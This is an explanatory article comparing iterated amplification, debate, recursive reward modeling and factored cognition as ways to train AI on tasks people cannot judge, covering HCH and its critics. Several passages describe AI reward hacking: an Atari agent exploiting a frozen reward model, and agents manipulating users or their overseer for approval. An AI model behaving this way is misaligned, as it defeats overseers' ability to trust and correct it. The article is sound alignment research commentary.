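# How recursive reward modeling, imitating expert reasoning and debate relate to iterated amplification

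## Training AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided

Iterated amplification, debate, recursive reward modeling and imitating expert reasoning are proposals for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do well nor reliably check. They are meant for the point at which ordinary ways of training a model stop working. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought, a small nonprofit, put them forward between 2016 and 2018. In each proposal, AI systems help produce the judgments or answers that other AI systems learn from, but the whole process is still supposed to rest on human judgment. The researchers did not quite agree on how different the proposals are.

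### Where a training signal comes from

A model can only improve if it gets feedback on how well it is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) calls this feedback the "training signal" and notes that the mathematics of machine learning takes it as given, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists answering emails among the simple tasks that AI might take over, but even this task has no built-in score.

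In supervised learning, someone supplies examples labeled with the right answers. For example, a user marks a few thousand old messages as urgent or not urgent, and the model learns to predict how the user would mark a new one.

Imitation learning applies the same idea to behavior. The examples are now the user's own replies, and the model learns to write what the user would have written. Leike and colleagues point out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as whoever it copies, though it may be faster and more consistent.

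Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples. The model, called an "agent" because it acts, tries out replies and receives a numerical reward for each one, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more frequent. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward. If the rule rewards an assistant for every message it clears from an inbox, the assistant may well learn to answer every message with "Noted."

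Learning a reward from human feedback replaces the written rule with a learned one. The user compares many pairs of draft replies and picks the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's predictions. The user has to be able to recognize a good reply, but doesn't have to write one or explain what makes it good. The user also doesn't have to look at every draft, because the reward model scores most of them.

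That last method was still new in 2018, and Leike and colleagues could cite successes mainly in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated motor control. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the method's use on language models from 2019. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that it is now used by default in training large language models.

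### Where the signal runs out

Now suppose one of the emails comes from the city's transport office and asks which of two designs for a public transit system the city should build. The user can tell whether the assistant's draft is polite and answers the question, but would find it much harder to tell whether the recommendation is right. None of the four methods solves this problem. There are no past questions with known correct answers to train on. The user's own reply would be a poor example to imitate. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for good transit systems. And if the user chooses between two drafts, they may simply pick the one that sounds better informed.

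The transit example comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). They write that an AI trained to imitate human judgments about the designs would copy judgments that may be far from the best available. One could instead train it to predict the long-run outcomes of transit systems, which would provide a real training signal, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

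They sort tasks by the source of the signal. It is "algorithmic" if a program can compute it, "human" if a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result, and "beyond human" if neither will do. Crossing this with the two main styles of learning gives six cells, each with an example:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
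| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Christiano and colleagues wrote that most machine learning in 2018 fell in the table's cells for image classification and game playing, with some work on learning data structures. They said researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from a human signal, the cell that contains driving, and they knew of no general method for the right-hand column. Work in the middle column has since grown into an industry, which fits the table fairly well.

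The right-hand column mixes several kinds of difficulty. Leike and colleagues list reasons why a person might be unable to evaluate an outcome. The material may be extremely technical, like x86 machine code, the instructions that the processor in an ordinary PC executes. It may be too complex to survey, like a corporate network or a folded protein, or the effects may come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

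The best-known example in the recursive reward modeling paper, an agent that writes a fantasy novel, is a milder case than machine code. Plenty of people can judge a fantasy novel, but they have to read all of it first, and reinforcement learning needs many judgments. Agents of that period could take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game. The main difficulty with the novel is therefore the time it takes to judge. A plot summary would save the reader time, and the reader could still check it against the book. A supervisor who cannot read machine code has to trust an explanation of it. A proposal that works for novels might therefore not work for machine code, and experiments on tasks like the novel give only limited evidence about tasks like machine code.

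OpenAI uses computer security as an example. No one can manage every detail of defending a large network. But a person can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can see that defending the network involves defending the servers, defending the routers and thinking about attacks that combine the two. Most of the proposals rest on the hope that people can judge the pieces of a task even when they cannot judge the whole task.

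Christiano and colleagues warn that when the accurate training signal is beyond human scale, people tend to substitute a short-term proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. The proxy becomes unreliable when a capable agent optimizes it hard. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximizes reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

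A small-scale version of this had already turned up in experiments. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 result on Atari games in which the experimenters took a fully trained reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time the reward that the model predicted went up while the actual game score plummeted. The agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated. People can judge Atari perfectly well, and there the game's own score exposed the failure. On a task beyond human judgment there would be no such score to look at. (The same experiments suggest a partial remedy, which is to keep collecting human feedback while the agent trains, but that remedy again depends on people who can tell good behavior from bad.)

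Seven years later, Dung and Mai describe the limit in much the same terms. They write that people training a highly capable system may want to reward a statement only if it is true, but be unable to tell whether it is. Researchers now use the name "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot check unaided.

### The people and the papers

Paul Christiano is the central figure in this work. He led research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed him to its board in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, also at OpenAI in 2018, was the lead author of the debate paper. Jan Leike led the paper on recursive reward modeling at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, with David Krueger,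 Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder and president of Ought, had a slightly different starting point from the others. He wanted machine learning to help with open-ended questions, such as whether to have a particular medical procedure. These questions have no clear metric, and there is no easy way to give feedback on an answer.

This comparison starts from a question asked by Wei Dai, a commenter who did not write any of these proposals. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* begins with posts to the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1994 and, from 2009, includes writing on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment.

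The proposals appeared in roughly this order:

- **2016.** Christiano published ALBA, an early version of what became iterated amplification. He was not yet at OpenAI. In June Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed him at UC Berkeley. That paper also put "scalable oversight" on the research agenda, in a narrower sense than today's: how to train an agent when human feedback is sparse.
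- **2017.** Christiano joined OpenAI. He and Leike were among the authors of a paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which trained agents on a reward learned from people's comparisons.
- **May 2018.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two agents argue before a human judge. In the same month Stuhlmüller presented Ought's work on factored cognition, the attempt to break sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks.
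- **October 2018.** Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first experiments with iterated amplification, which alternates between giving an agent help and training a faster agent on the result. OpenAI announced the work on 22 October.
- **19 November 2018.** The DeepMind paper appeared. Its main proposal was recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained earlier help the user to evaluate the next one. As an alternative it described imitating expert reasoning, where a model copies the steps by which an expert splits up a question.

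The three teams were in close contact. Christiano was on Ought's board as well as on OpenAI's staff. Leike and colleagues thank Christiano, Stuhlmüller and Irving for detailed feedback. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, thanks Christiano and Leike, and describes its subject as a central component of Christiano's approach. Separate employers and separate papers are therefore weak evidence that the ideas are separate, although people who read each other's drafts can still have different ideas.

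### Wei Dai's question

Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind paper on LessWrong on 20 November, in *New safety research agenda*. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's agenda. Wei Dai wrote that Christiano had already described something very similar, with both the reward modeling and the recursion, as one possible way to carry out his own approach, and asked whether there were any substantial differences.

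Wei Dai asked this question because a yes would be both good news and a disappointment. It would be good news because Christiano's agenda needed more people. It would be disappointing because it would imply that DeepMind was probably not about to produce a more promising approach based on machine learning, or even another "uncorrelated" one.

Dung and Mai, writing seven years later about AI safety methods in general, give the arithmetic behind that word. Suppose there are ten methods, each with a 10 percent chance of failing and each enough on its own to keep a system safe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten methods fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all the methods fail at once or not at all, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single method. With four methods, the chance is one in ten thousand if failures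 are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The 10 percent figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the failure rate of any of the 2018 proposals.

The sum also assumes that all the methods protect the same system at the same time. A developer might combine some of them, but they are largely alternative ways of training a model, and the benefit of having several is that researchers can try another if the first works poorly. Dung and Mai similarly recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve. A reserve only helps if someone notices in time that the first method has failed, and if the second does not fail for the same reason. Noticing in time is hard to count on when the tasks are ones that people cannot check.

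The proposals are unlikely to fail completely independently or always together, so it helps to know which assumptions they share. One shared assumption may be the idea from the network security example that people can break a hard problem into parts they can judge. If that is false for the most important problems, every method that depends on it will fail on them.

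## Iterated amplification as a two-part training scheme

Iterated amplification alternates between two procedures, amplification and distillation. Amplification turns an agent into a slower, more capable system, usually by putting a person in charge of several copies of the agent. Distillation trains a fast agent from that slow system. In a comment under Vika's post, Christiano described the output of each procedure as the input to the next round of the other.

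*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) uses the example of a personal assistant. A person first trains an agent to do the job roughly as they would. The agent is no better than the person, but it works much faster and can run in many copies. The person can give one copy the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and a third the personal budget, then use the results to make better decisions than they would alone. The person and the copies together are the amplified system. This system is slow and expensive, so a second agent learns to reproduce what it does, and the person then works with copies of the second agent. The same person stays in charge in every round and has better assistants each time.

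Christiano's definition doesn't specify how the person splits up the work, or even require a person. He thought it reasonably likely that the process would eventually start from some simple core of trustworthy reasoning instead. The October 2018 paper describes one particular way to fill in these details.

### The 2018 version

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert and X for the agent. Amplify^H(X) is the composite system, in which H and several copies of X work on a problem together. X then learns from Amplify^H(X) just as it would ordinarily learn from H alone. Anyone who wants to build this has three design choices to make:

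- Which tasks should X learn? The range has to be broad enough to make X a useful assistant. The paper uses question answering.
- How does amplification work? The paper uses delegation. H reads a question, puts a series of subquestions to X, and works out an answer from the replies.
- How does X learn from the result? The paper uses supervised learning, so X learns to predict the answers that Amplify^H(X) gives.

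Christiano and colleagues trained X with supervised learning, but suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximize it. Iterated amplification therefore doesn't require imitation, although they tested only an imitative version.

A person could not answer millions of training questions in this way. The paper therefore adds a second model, H', which learns to predict the person's decisions: which subquestion to ask next, and what final answer to give. H' should need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. Four processes run at the same time:

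1. The system draws a question, and H answers it with help from X by asking a fixed number of subquestions. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. H' trains on these transcripts to predict what H did at each point.
3. The system draws many more questions, answers them with H' in the place of H, and stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains on those questions and answers.

H has to keep working throughout. X's replies change as X improves, and H' has to learn how H responds to the new ones.

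At the start X answers at random, so its help is useless and the amplified system is no better than H alone. X first learns the answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions that break down into easy ones, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. In each round, X is trained to match a system modestly better than itself. The improvement per round can be small, and splitting up the questions can be inefficient. If ten copies of X together do only 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them.

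### Applying a permutation eight times

One of the paper's tasks is easy to follow by hand. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Christiano and colleagues give X a permutation σ and ask where an item ends up after k applications, which they write σ^k(x). Training starts with eight items, so take this rule as an example:

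| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 4 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

After eight applications, item 1 ends up at 7, following the path 1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 1 → 4 → 2 → 7.

H never sees the whole rule. H can look up a single application, such as σ(1) = 4, and always gets the correct answer. The paper calls these lookups "primitive questions", and they are the amplified system's only source of information about the permutation. For longer questions H halves the number of steps: σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), with one more lookup at the end if the number is odd. Training then goes roughly like this:

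- **Two steps.** H needs no help from X. It looks up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 2, so σ^2(1) = 2. X learns to answer two-step questions directly.
- **Four steps.** H asks X for σ^2(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ^2(2) and gets 5. So σ^4(1) = 5, and X learns to answer four-step questions directly.
- **Eight steps.** H asks X for σ^4(1) and gets 5, then asks for σ^4(5) and gets 7. So σ^8(1) = 7.

After this, X can answer 7 without any subquestions. The complete tree behind that answer has two four-step questions, four two-step questions and eight lookups, but training never has to run the whole tree because each round uses only one level of splitting. Christiano and colleagues stress that the splitting only generates training data, and that X may end up solving the task in a different way. For instance, it might learn to use the fact that item 1 sits in a loop of five, so eight steps lead to the same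 place as three.

The paper's appendix fits this picture, since the amplified system quickly reaches full accuracy on questions with two or three applications, which it can answer without X. The longest questions involve 32 to 63 applications. However, the real training process mixes questions of all lengths instead of running in separate rounds. It gives equal shares to 2–3 steps, 4–7 steps, 8–15 steps and so on, so that X gets practice on every subquestion H might ask. This is easy to arrange for permutations, but for realistic tasks the designer would have to work out which subquestions will come up.

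An eight-step answer depends on two four-step answers, and both usually have to be right. If X answered four-step questions correctly 99 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, the amplified system would get about 98 percent of eight-step questions right. The appendix reports the same pattern. The amplified system is slightly less accurate at each depth than X is one depth below, and X is less accurate than the amplified system it copies.

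### The experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks of this kind. A short hand-written program replaced the person in all five.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications? | Ask for half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x in a list of definitions? | Look up x := f(y, z), ask for y and z, look up the result | 6,000 |
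| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to a labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Ask for the first stop on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

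They compared this with ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers, which used tens of millions of labeled examples. Iterated amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question (the paper rounds this to tens of thousands), and X learned the tasks almost as quickly as with supervised learning. Iterated amplification roughly doubled the computation per question, because each training answer requires between 3 and 10 calls to X and H'.

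Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that have no answer key, so nobody expected it to beat supervised learning here. The experiment showed that training can work without an answer key, even though X learns from answers that X itself helped to produce. Learning this way could easily have failed. To keep the process stable, Christiano and colleagues had an averaged version of X answer the subquestions, so that a sudden change in X would not immediately change its own training data.

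The comparison of 24,000 demonstrations with tens of millions of examples comes from tasks where splitting a question is trivial. They expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, since H' might have to be something like a high-quality language model.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that their experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. In their sketch for the two transit designs, the person compares usefulness, cost and risk. Cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction cost into finding similar projects and estimating how this one differs. Someone then has to combine the answers, which requires value judgments that halving permutations does not, such as how much disruption now is worth how much saving later.

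### HCH

If imitation were perfect and the tree of helpers could grow without limit, the imitative version would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". He defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* in January 2016, well before the experiments. In his example, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition yet of a person's "enlightened judgment", although he added that it had plenty of problems.

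Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also arrives at HCH, but starts from a finite version in which each person has 15 minutes. Someone who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask another person for 300 × 5,019, ask others for the rest, and add up the replies. Those people can ask for help too, up to some total number of calls. With no limit on calls, this becomes HCH.

HCH may not always give an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree goes on forever and nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and otherwise asks only simpler questions, the process ends. Circular questions are a worse problem, because more than one set of answers can then fit the definition. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique in such cases and that someone would have to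 rule out the bad solutions.

Estimates of how capable HCH would be are guesswork. The same commenter proposed a tree with ten levels, where each person thinks for one day and can ask the level below ten questions. That adds up to about 1.1 billion person-days of thought, or three million years. Christiano estimated that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

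In this original version, now usually called weak HCH, a copy of Hugh answers one question and cannot be consulted again. Strong HCH lets Hugh send follow-up messages to the same copy, and a message can contain a pointer to another copy for the recipient to consult. Pointers can also stand for data, which makes it possible to give the person at the top a list of a million items to sort. Ought notes that people who can use pointers and call on each other can together carry out any computation that a computer can. This removes one limit on what the tree can do, but it also means that the people in it might run a program that none of them understands.

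A trained agent could only approximate either version. Christiano proposed a realizable form of HCH in which a prediction algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Its answers can't be more capable than the predictor, and his intuition was that they would probably be less capable.

### The inductive safety argument

None of this yet gives a reason to think that the final agent is safe. Christiano's argument for that has the form of a proof by induction. Start with an aligned agent. If every round turns an aligned agent into a more capable aligned agent, all the later ones are aligned too. In his comment under Vika's post, he gave three premises:

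1. Amplification preserves alignment, or some similar property.
2. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent in training.
3. Amplification produces experts that are smart enough.

He presented this as a hope. He also expected that either amplification or distillation would turn out to contain almost all the difficulty.

The best-known objections come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published them in May 2018 with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky disputed the first premise, arguing that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. In his example, a great many decent people each carry out one step of a computer program by hand. None of them can see what the program is for, so their decency doesn't affect what it does. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after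 John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules to produce Chinese sentences he doesn't understand.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on aligned parts to guarantee an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. This premise is more careful than "amplification preserves alignment", but it depends on people being able to split up hard intellectual work without starting a dangerous search in any of the parts. Christiano thought the real disagreement was over whether people can do this, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

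*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related worry about having AI agents do alignment research. It argues that this could lead developers to release a misaligned system by mistake, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Individual results may contain undetected errors, and the agents may combine even correct results into a misleading safety assessment.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong (2018) objects to the word "preserve" because an agent is normally aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. But each round gives the next agent new tasks and options, and its good behavior with the old ones doesn't determine how it will use the new ones.

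Armstrong also doubts that H would stay in control. In late rounds H would depend on AI agents for summaries and forecasts, and they could steer H by choosing which true statements to make. If H runs several copies of an agent, accepts the first plan H likes and stops the rest, distillation favors agents that win H's approval quickly. After a few rounds they may be very good at manipulating H. One reader replied that the property to preserve is corrigibility, a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control, which may be easier to learn than a complete set of values. The reader conceded that this "may well be a mirage".

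The problem with the second premise is that copies are imperfect. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and found this the most interesting idea in the approach. But he thought exact imitation was harder than superior ability. People are much smarter than pocket calculators and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. If the imitation is only approximate, training can check that an agent does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. His example is an AI that writes a program for solving Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can test whether the program solves cubes, but they may not think to test whether it also uses the computer's memory to send cell phone signals.

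Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan didn't rely on it. This is why the second premise requires a smart enough expert. An overseer that is more capable than the agent, and can partly see how the agent reached its decision, might notice the hidden side effect. He also wanted separate methods for finding situations in which an agent would fail badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed" if either turned out to be impossible. So distillation is safe only with two further techniques that did not yet exist. The 2018 experiments measured how often X was right, so they provide no evidence about side effects of this kind.

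Yudkowsky challenged the third premise by describing a team whose members each live for one day, starting out with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. Christiano thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. According to Cotra, this requires that there be a threshold of general ability above which someone can solve any solvable problem, given unlimited time and memory and equally able assistants, and that at least some human experts be above it. That is a strong assumption, and Christiano wasn't sure of it. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he asked for arguments that his approach would fail, and his first example of a possibly fatal obstacle was that amplification might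 not work for some important parts of cognition.

The first and third premises are also hard to satisfy together. The people in strong HCH could become arbitrarily capable by running the right program by hand, but they would then be the clerks in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. Christiano conceded that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would put the plan "back to square one". The argument only works if the work can be divided so that the team becomes much more capable while its members still understand enough of what they are doing.

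All three premises have to hold many times in a row, so nearly holding may not be enough. Suppose each round preserves alignment with a probability of 99.9 percent, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 100 rounds is about 90 percent, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is about 37 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real failure rate or how many rounds would be necessary. Ought points out that the same problem arises within a single tree, where more calls make it more likely that one of them fails. Taking a majority vote among several copies helps against random mistakes. If three copies each make a mistake once in a thousand times, independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. But copies of the same model are likely to share many of their mistakes, and a majority vote can't catch those.

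Armstrong compares the process to a random walk in which every step passes an imperfect local check and nothing pulls the agent back toward the right destination. Christiano addresses this concern in his replies to Yudkowsky, arguing that some errors matter more than others. The copies can be much less competent than the originals and make many mistakes, as long as they don't start optimizing for something else. Amplification then has to make up for the lost competence, which is a problem but not a catastrophe. An error in an agent's goal is harder to recover from, because copies of that agent help train the next one.

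## Factored cognition and imitating expert reasoning

Iterated amplification only makes an agent more capable if someone can split hard work into parts that weaker helpers can do. Researchers use "factored cognition" to mean both this kind of splitting and the claim that it works on most hard problems. Imitating expert reasoning, which the DeepMind paper describes, is a way to train a model. Factored cognition is not a training method in either sense, although people sometimes discuss it as if it were.

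### A mechanism, a hypothesis and a training procedure

Ought illustrates the mechanism with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. Alone, you would probably run out of time before you had learned the vocabulary. Now suppose you get up to 100 assistants, who are fast copies of you with 15 minutes each, and each assistant gets 100 more. That makes up to 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a working year, though no one in the group has studied physics for longer than 15 minutes.

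The hypothesis is that such a group could solve most hard problems. In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller split it into two questions. The first is whether many short contributions can match one person working on a problem for a long time, for essentially all important tasks. The second is whether a big enough group can beat every other systematic way of solving problems. Christiano's agenda needs a fairly strong yes to both, since a safe AI system would not help much if everyone used a rival method that worked better.

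People can test the factored cognition hypothesis without machine learning by splitting questions among themselves. Imitating expert reasoning adds a model that learns to copy how an expert splits questions and combines the answers. Ought wanted to record people's reasoning to train such a model, since a model can only learn to deliberate from data about deliberation. The only concrete way Ought knew to get this data was to have people think in explicit steps, each with little context.

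The factored cognition hypothesis and the training procedure can fail independently. A model might copy the expert perfectly and still be useless for problems that can't be broken into smaller ones. It might also fail to learn how the expert breaks down the problems that can be.

### Counting pineapples

Leike and colleagues describe imitating expert reasoning in section 7.5 of their paper. An expert writes out some reasoning in steps of any size they choose, which can include steps that people normally take silently. A model then learns to reproduce the procedure. Given a question Q, it writes subquestions Q₁ to Q_k, calls itself to answer each one, and combines the answers A₁ to A_k into an answer A. Each call can produce its own subquestions.

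Their example is the number of pineapples in Denmark. The model makes a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from quantities that are easier to guess. Leike and colleagues list three subquestions without answering them, so the figures here are only illustrative:

| Subquestion | Answer | Possible reasoning one level down |
|---|---|---|
| How many people live in Denmark? | 6 million | None needed |
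| How many pineapples does the average Dane eat in a year? | 2 | Half of Danes eat pineapple, and those who do eat four a year |
| How long does a pineapple stay in storage? | 10 days | Three days in a warehouse, three in a shop, four in a kitchen |

Danes then eat 12 million pineapples a year, or about 33,000 a day. If the country holds ten days' supply, it contains roughly 330,000 pineapples.

So far the model can do no more than the expert. Leike and colleagues suggest three ways to improve it. The first is to run many copies at once or run them faster. Copies could answer the three subquestions at the same time, or a hundred copies could each make an estimate in a different way, with the median taken as the answer.

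Another improvement, equivalent to distillation, is to train a new model that predicts the answer without expanding the subquestions. It would learn to go straight from the pineapple question to 330,000. Leike and colleagues compare it to a value network, the part of a Go program that judges a position without searching through the moves that could follow. Much larger questions become practical to answer, because a model working out the amount of fruit in Europe can use the pineapple estimate as a single step. However, the new model's answer doesn't come with reasoning that a person can check, unless someone runs the slower model as well.

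The remaining improvement is to search for inconsistencies in the expert's reasoning and resolve them. Suppose the copied expert also estimates that Denmark imports 3 million pineapples a year. Danes can't be eating 12 million, since Denmark doesn't grow any, so at least one estimate has to change. This search can find errors without knowing the correct answers, although it will miss a mistake that all the answers share.

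The splitting itself causes some inconsistencies. If one of the two pineapples per person comes in cans, and cans sit in cupboards for a year, Denmark has about 6.2 million pineapples, nearly 19 times the first estimate. The helper who estimated consumption was right to include cans, and the helper who estimated storage time gave a sensible answer for fresh fruit. But neither saw the other's answer, and the person who multiplied the numbers had no reason to suspect that only one of them covered canned fruit.

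Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, give an example of a bad plan made from good parts. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has one routine that asks a person which restaurants they like, one that finds a restaurant on everybody's list, and one that books a table. If the agent books every restaurant that anyone likes before it looks for one that everyone likes, the group ends up with unwanted reservations. Mai and colleagues call the hope that good parts will add up to a good whole "part-to-complete generalization". They suggest limiting how an agent may combine the parts, such as by banning loops inside loops, which would have prevented the extra bookings, but they report no experiments.

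The safety argument for imitating expert reasoning is weak where it moves from the expert to the model. Leike and colleagues write that if the expert's reasoning is aligned with the user, one could hope that the improved model is aligned too. They expected the method to produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust than those from recursive reward modeling, but thought it might not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and whether the task is easier to evaluate than to do.

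Leike and colleagues call both methods instances of iterated amplification. William Saunders, who worked on Ought's experiments, was more specific in 2019 and identified imitating expert reasoning with the imitative version of amplification. Saunders described it in five steps:

1. Collect examples from experts of how to break up problems and combine the results.
2. Train a model to imitate what an expert would do at each step.
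3. Amplification: have a large number of copies of the model work together.
4. Distillation: train a model to imitate what the copies did together.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with better performance each time.

Saunders's list fits section 7.5 well. Running many copies is step 3, and predicting answers directly is step 4. However, section 7.5 doesn't spell out the repetition, and the list doesn't include the search for inconsistencies. The list also fits the 2018 experiments, where H' corresponds to the model in step 2 and X to the model in step 4. But Saunders collects the experts' examples once, at the start, while H gave demonstrations throughout the 2018 training.

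### Splitting work among people

By late 2019, Ought had moved from experiments in which people split up a task to experiments in which they split up the evaluation of an expert's work. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports one of these. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be either true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

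The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. One judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true, given its quotes. Another might decide whether the main claim followed from the subclaims. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments.

Judges who saw only the main claim were 55 percent accurate, about the same as chance. Quotes raised accuracy to 65 percent, and subclaims with quotes raised it to 69 percent. In the version with subclaims, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the pass mark for a step, and how to pool different judges' estimates, after seeing the results. With other settings, accuracy for the same arguments fell as low as 55 percent. Ought also could not tell whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

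The rule that every step must pass helps explain why so many true claims failed. If judges independently accept each sound step 80 percent of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41 percent of the time. The real arguments averaged 4.2 steps and the judges disagreed a lot, so a similar pass rate is unsurprising.

Some evidence doesn't fit into a quote, and this problem was harder to fix. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. They were actually immature twenty-somethings, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. Another reviewer showed that they liked a film by describing scene after scene of a decent woman putting up with other people's rudeness, but no single sentence gave much evidence of the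 film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like these.

In a separate experiment, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in short turns, each passing notes to the next person. In the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, one player recalls that a puzzle about primes needed a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The organizer thought the relay provided little evidence about factored cognition in general.

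That caution is reasonable, but it also suggests that the hypothesis is hard to test. Supporters expected enormous trees, not a few dozen people with 15 minutes each, to do hard textbook exercises, and they expected most of the work in those trees to go into finding good ways to split the problem. A failed experiment with a small group is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, and nobody can afford a large experiment with people.

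### Splitting work among copies of a model

Language models make much larger trees practical. EleutherAI, a group known for open language models, ran an early test in which GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. Writing out each intermediate step raised its accuracy on the simplest expressions from 15 to 66 percent. With three levels of nesting, accuracy rose from 1.6 to 17 percent, but it stayed low because one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

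The steps in that test were all in one text, like a person's scratch paper. In another test, GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, with a separate call for each piece. Accuracy rose from 2.8 to 22 percent at one level of nesting and from zero to 0.9 percent at three. Worked steps made almost no difference on math word problems, where GPT-3 scored 22 percent and guessing would score 20. EleutherAI suspected that the difficult part was turning the words into the right calculation, which the worked examples didn't explain.

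*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found that answering subquestions in separate calls lowered accuracy. A model got 86.0 percent of 1,200 multiple-choice questions right when it reasoned step by step in a single text, and 85.6 percent when it wrote subquestions and answers in a single text. When it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, accuracy fell to 81.8 percent, slightly above the 79.7 percent it scored with examples but no reasoning. Some subquestions didn't make sense out of context.

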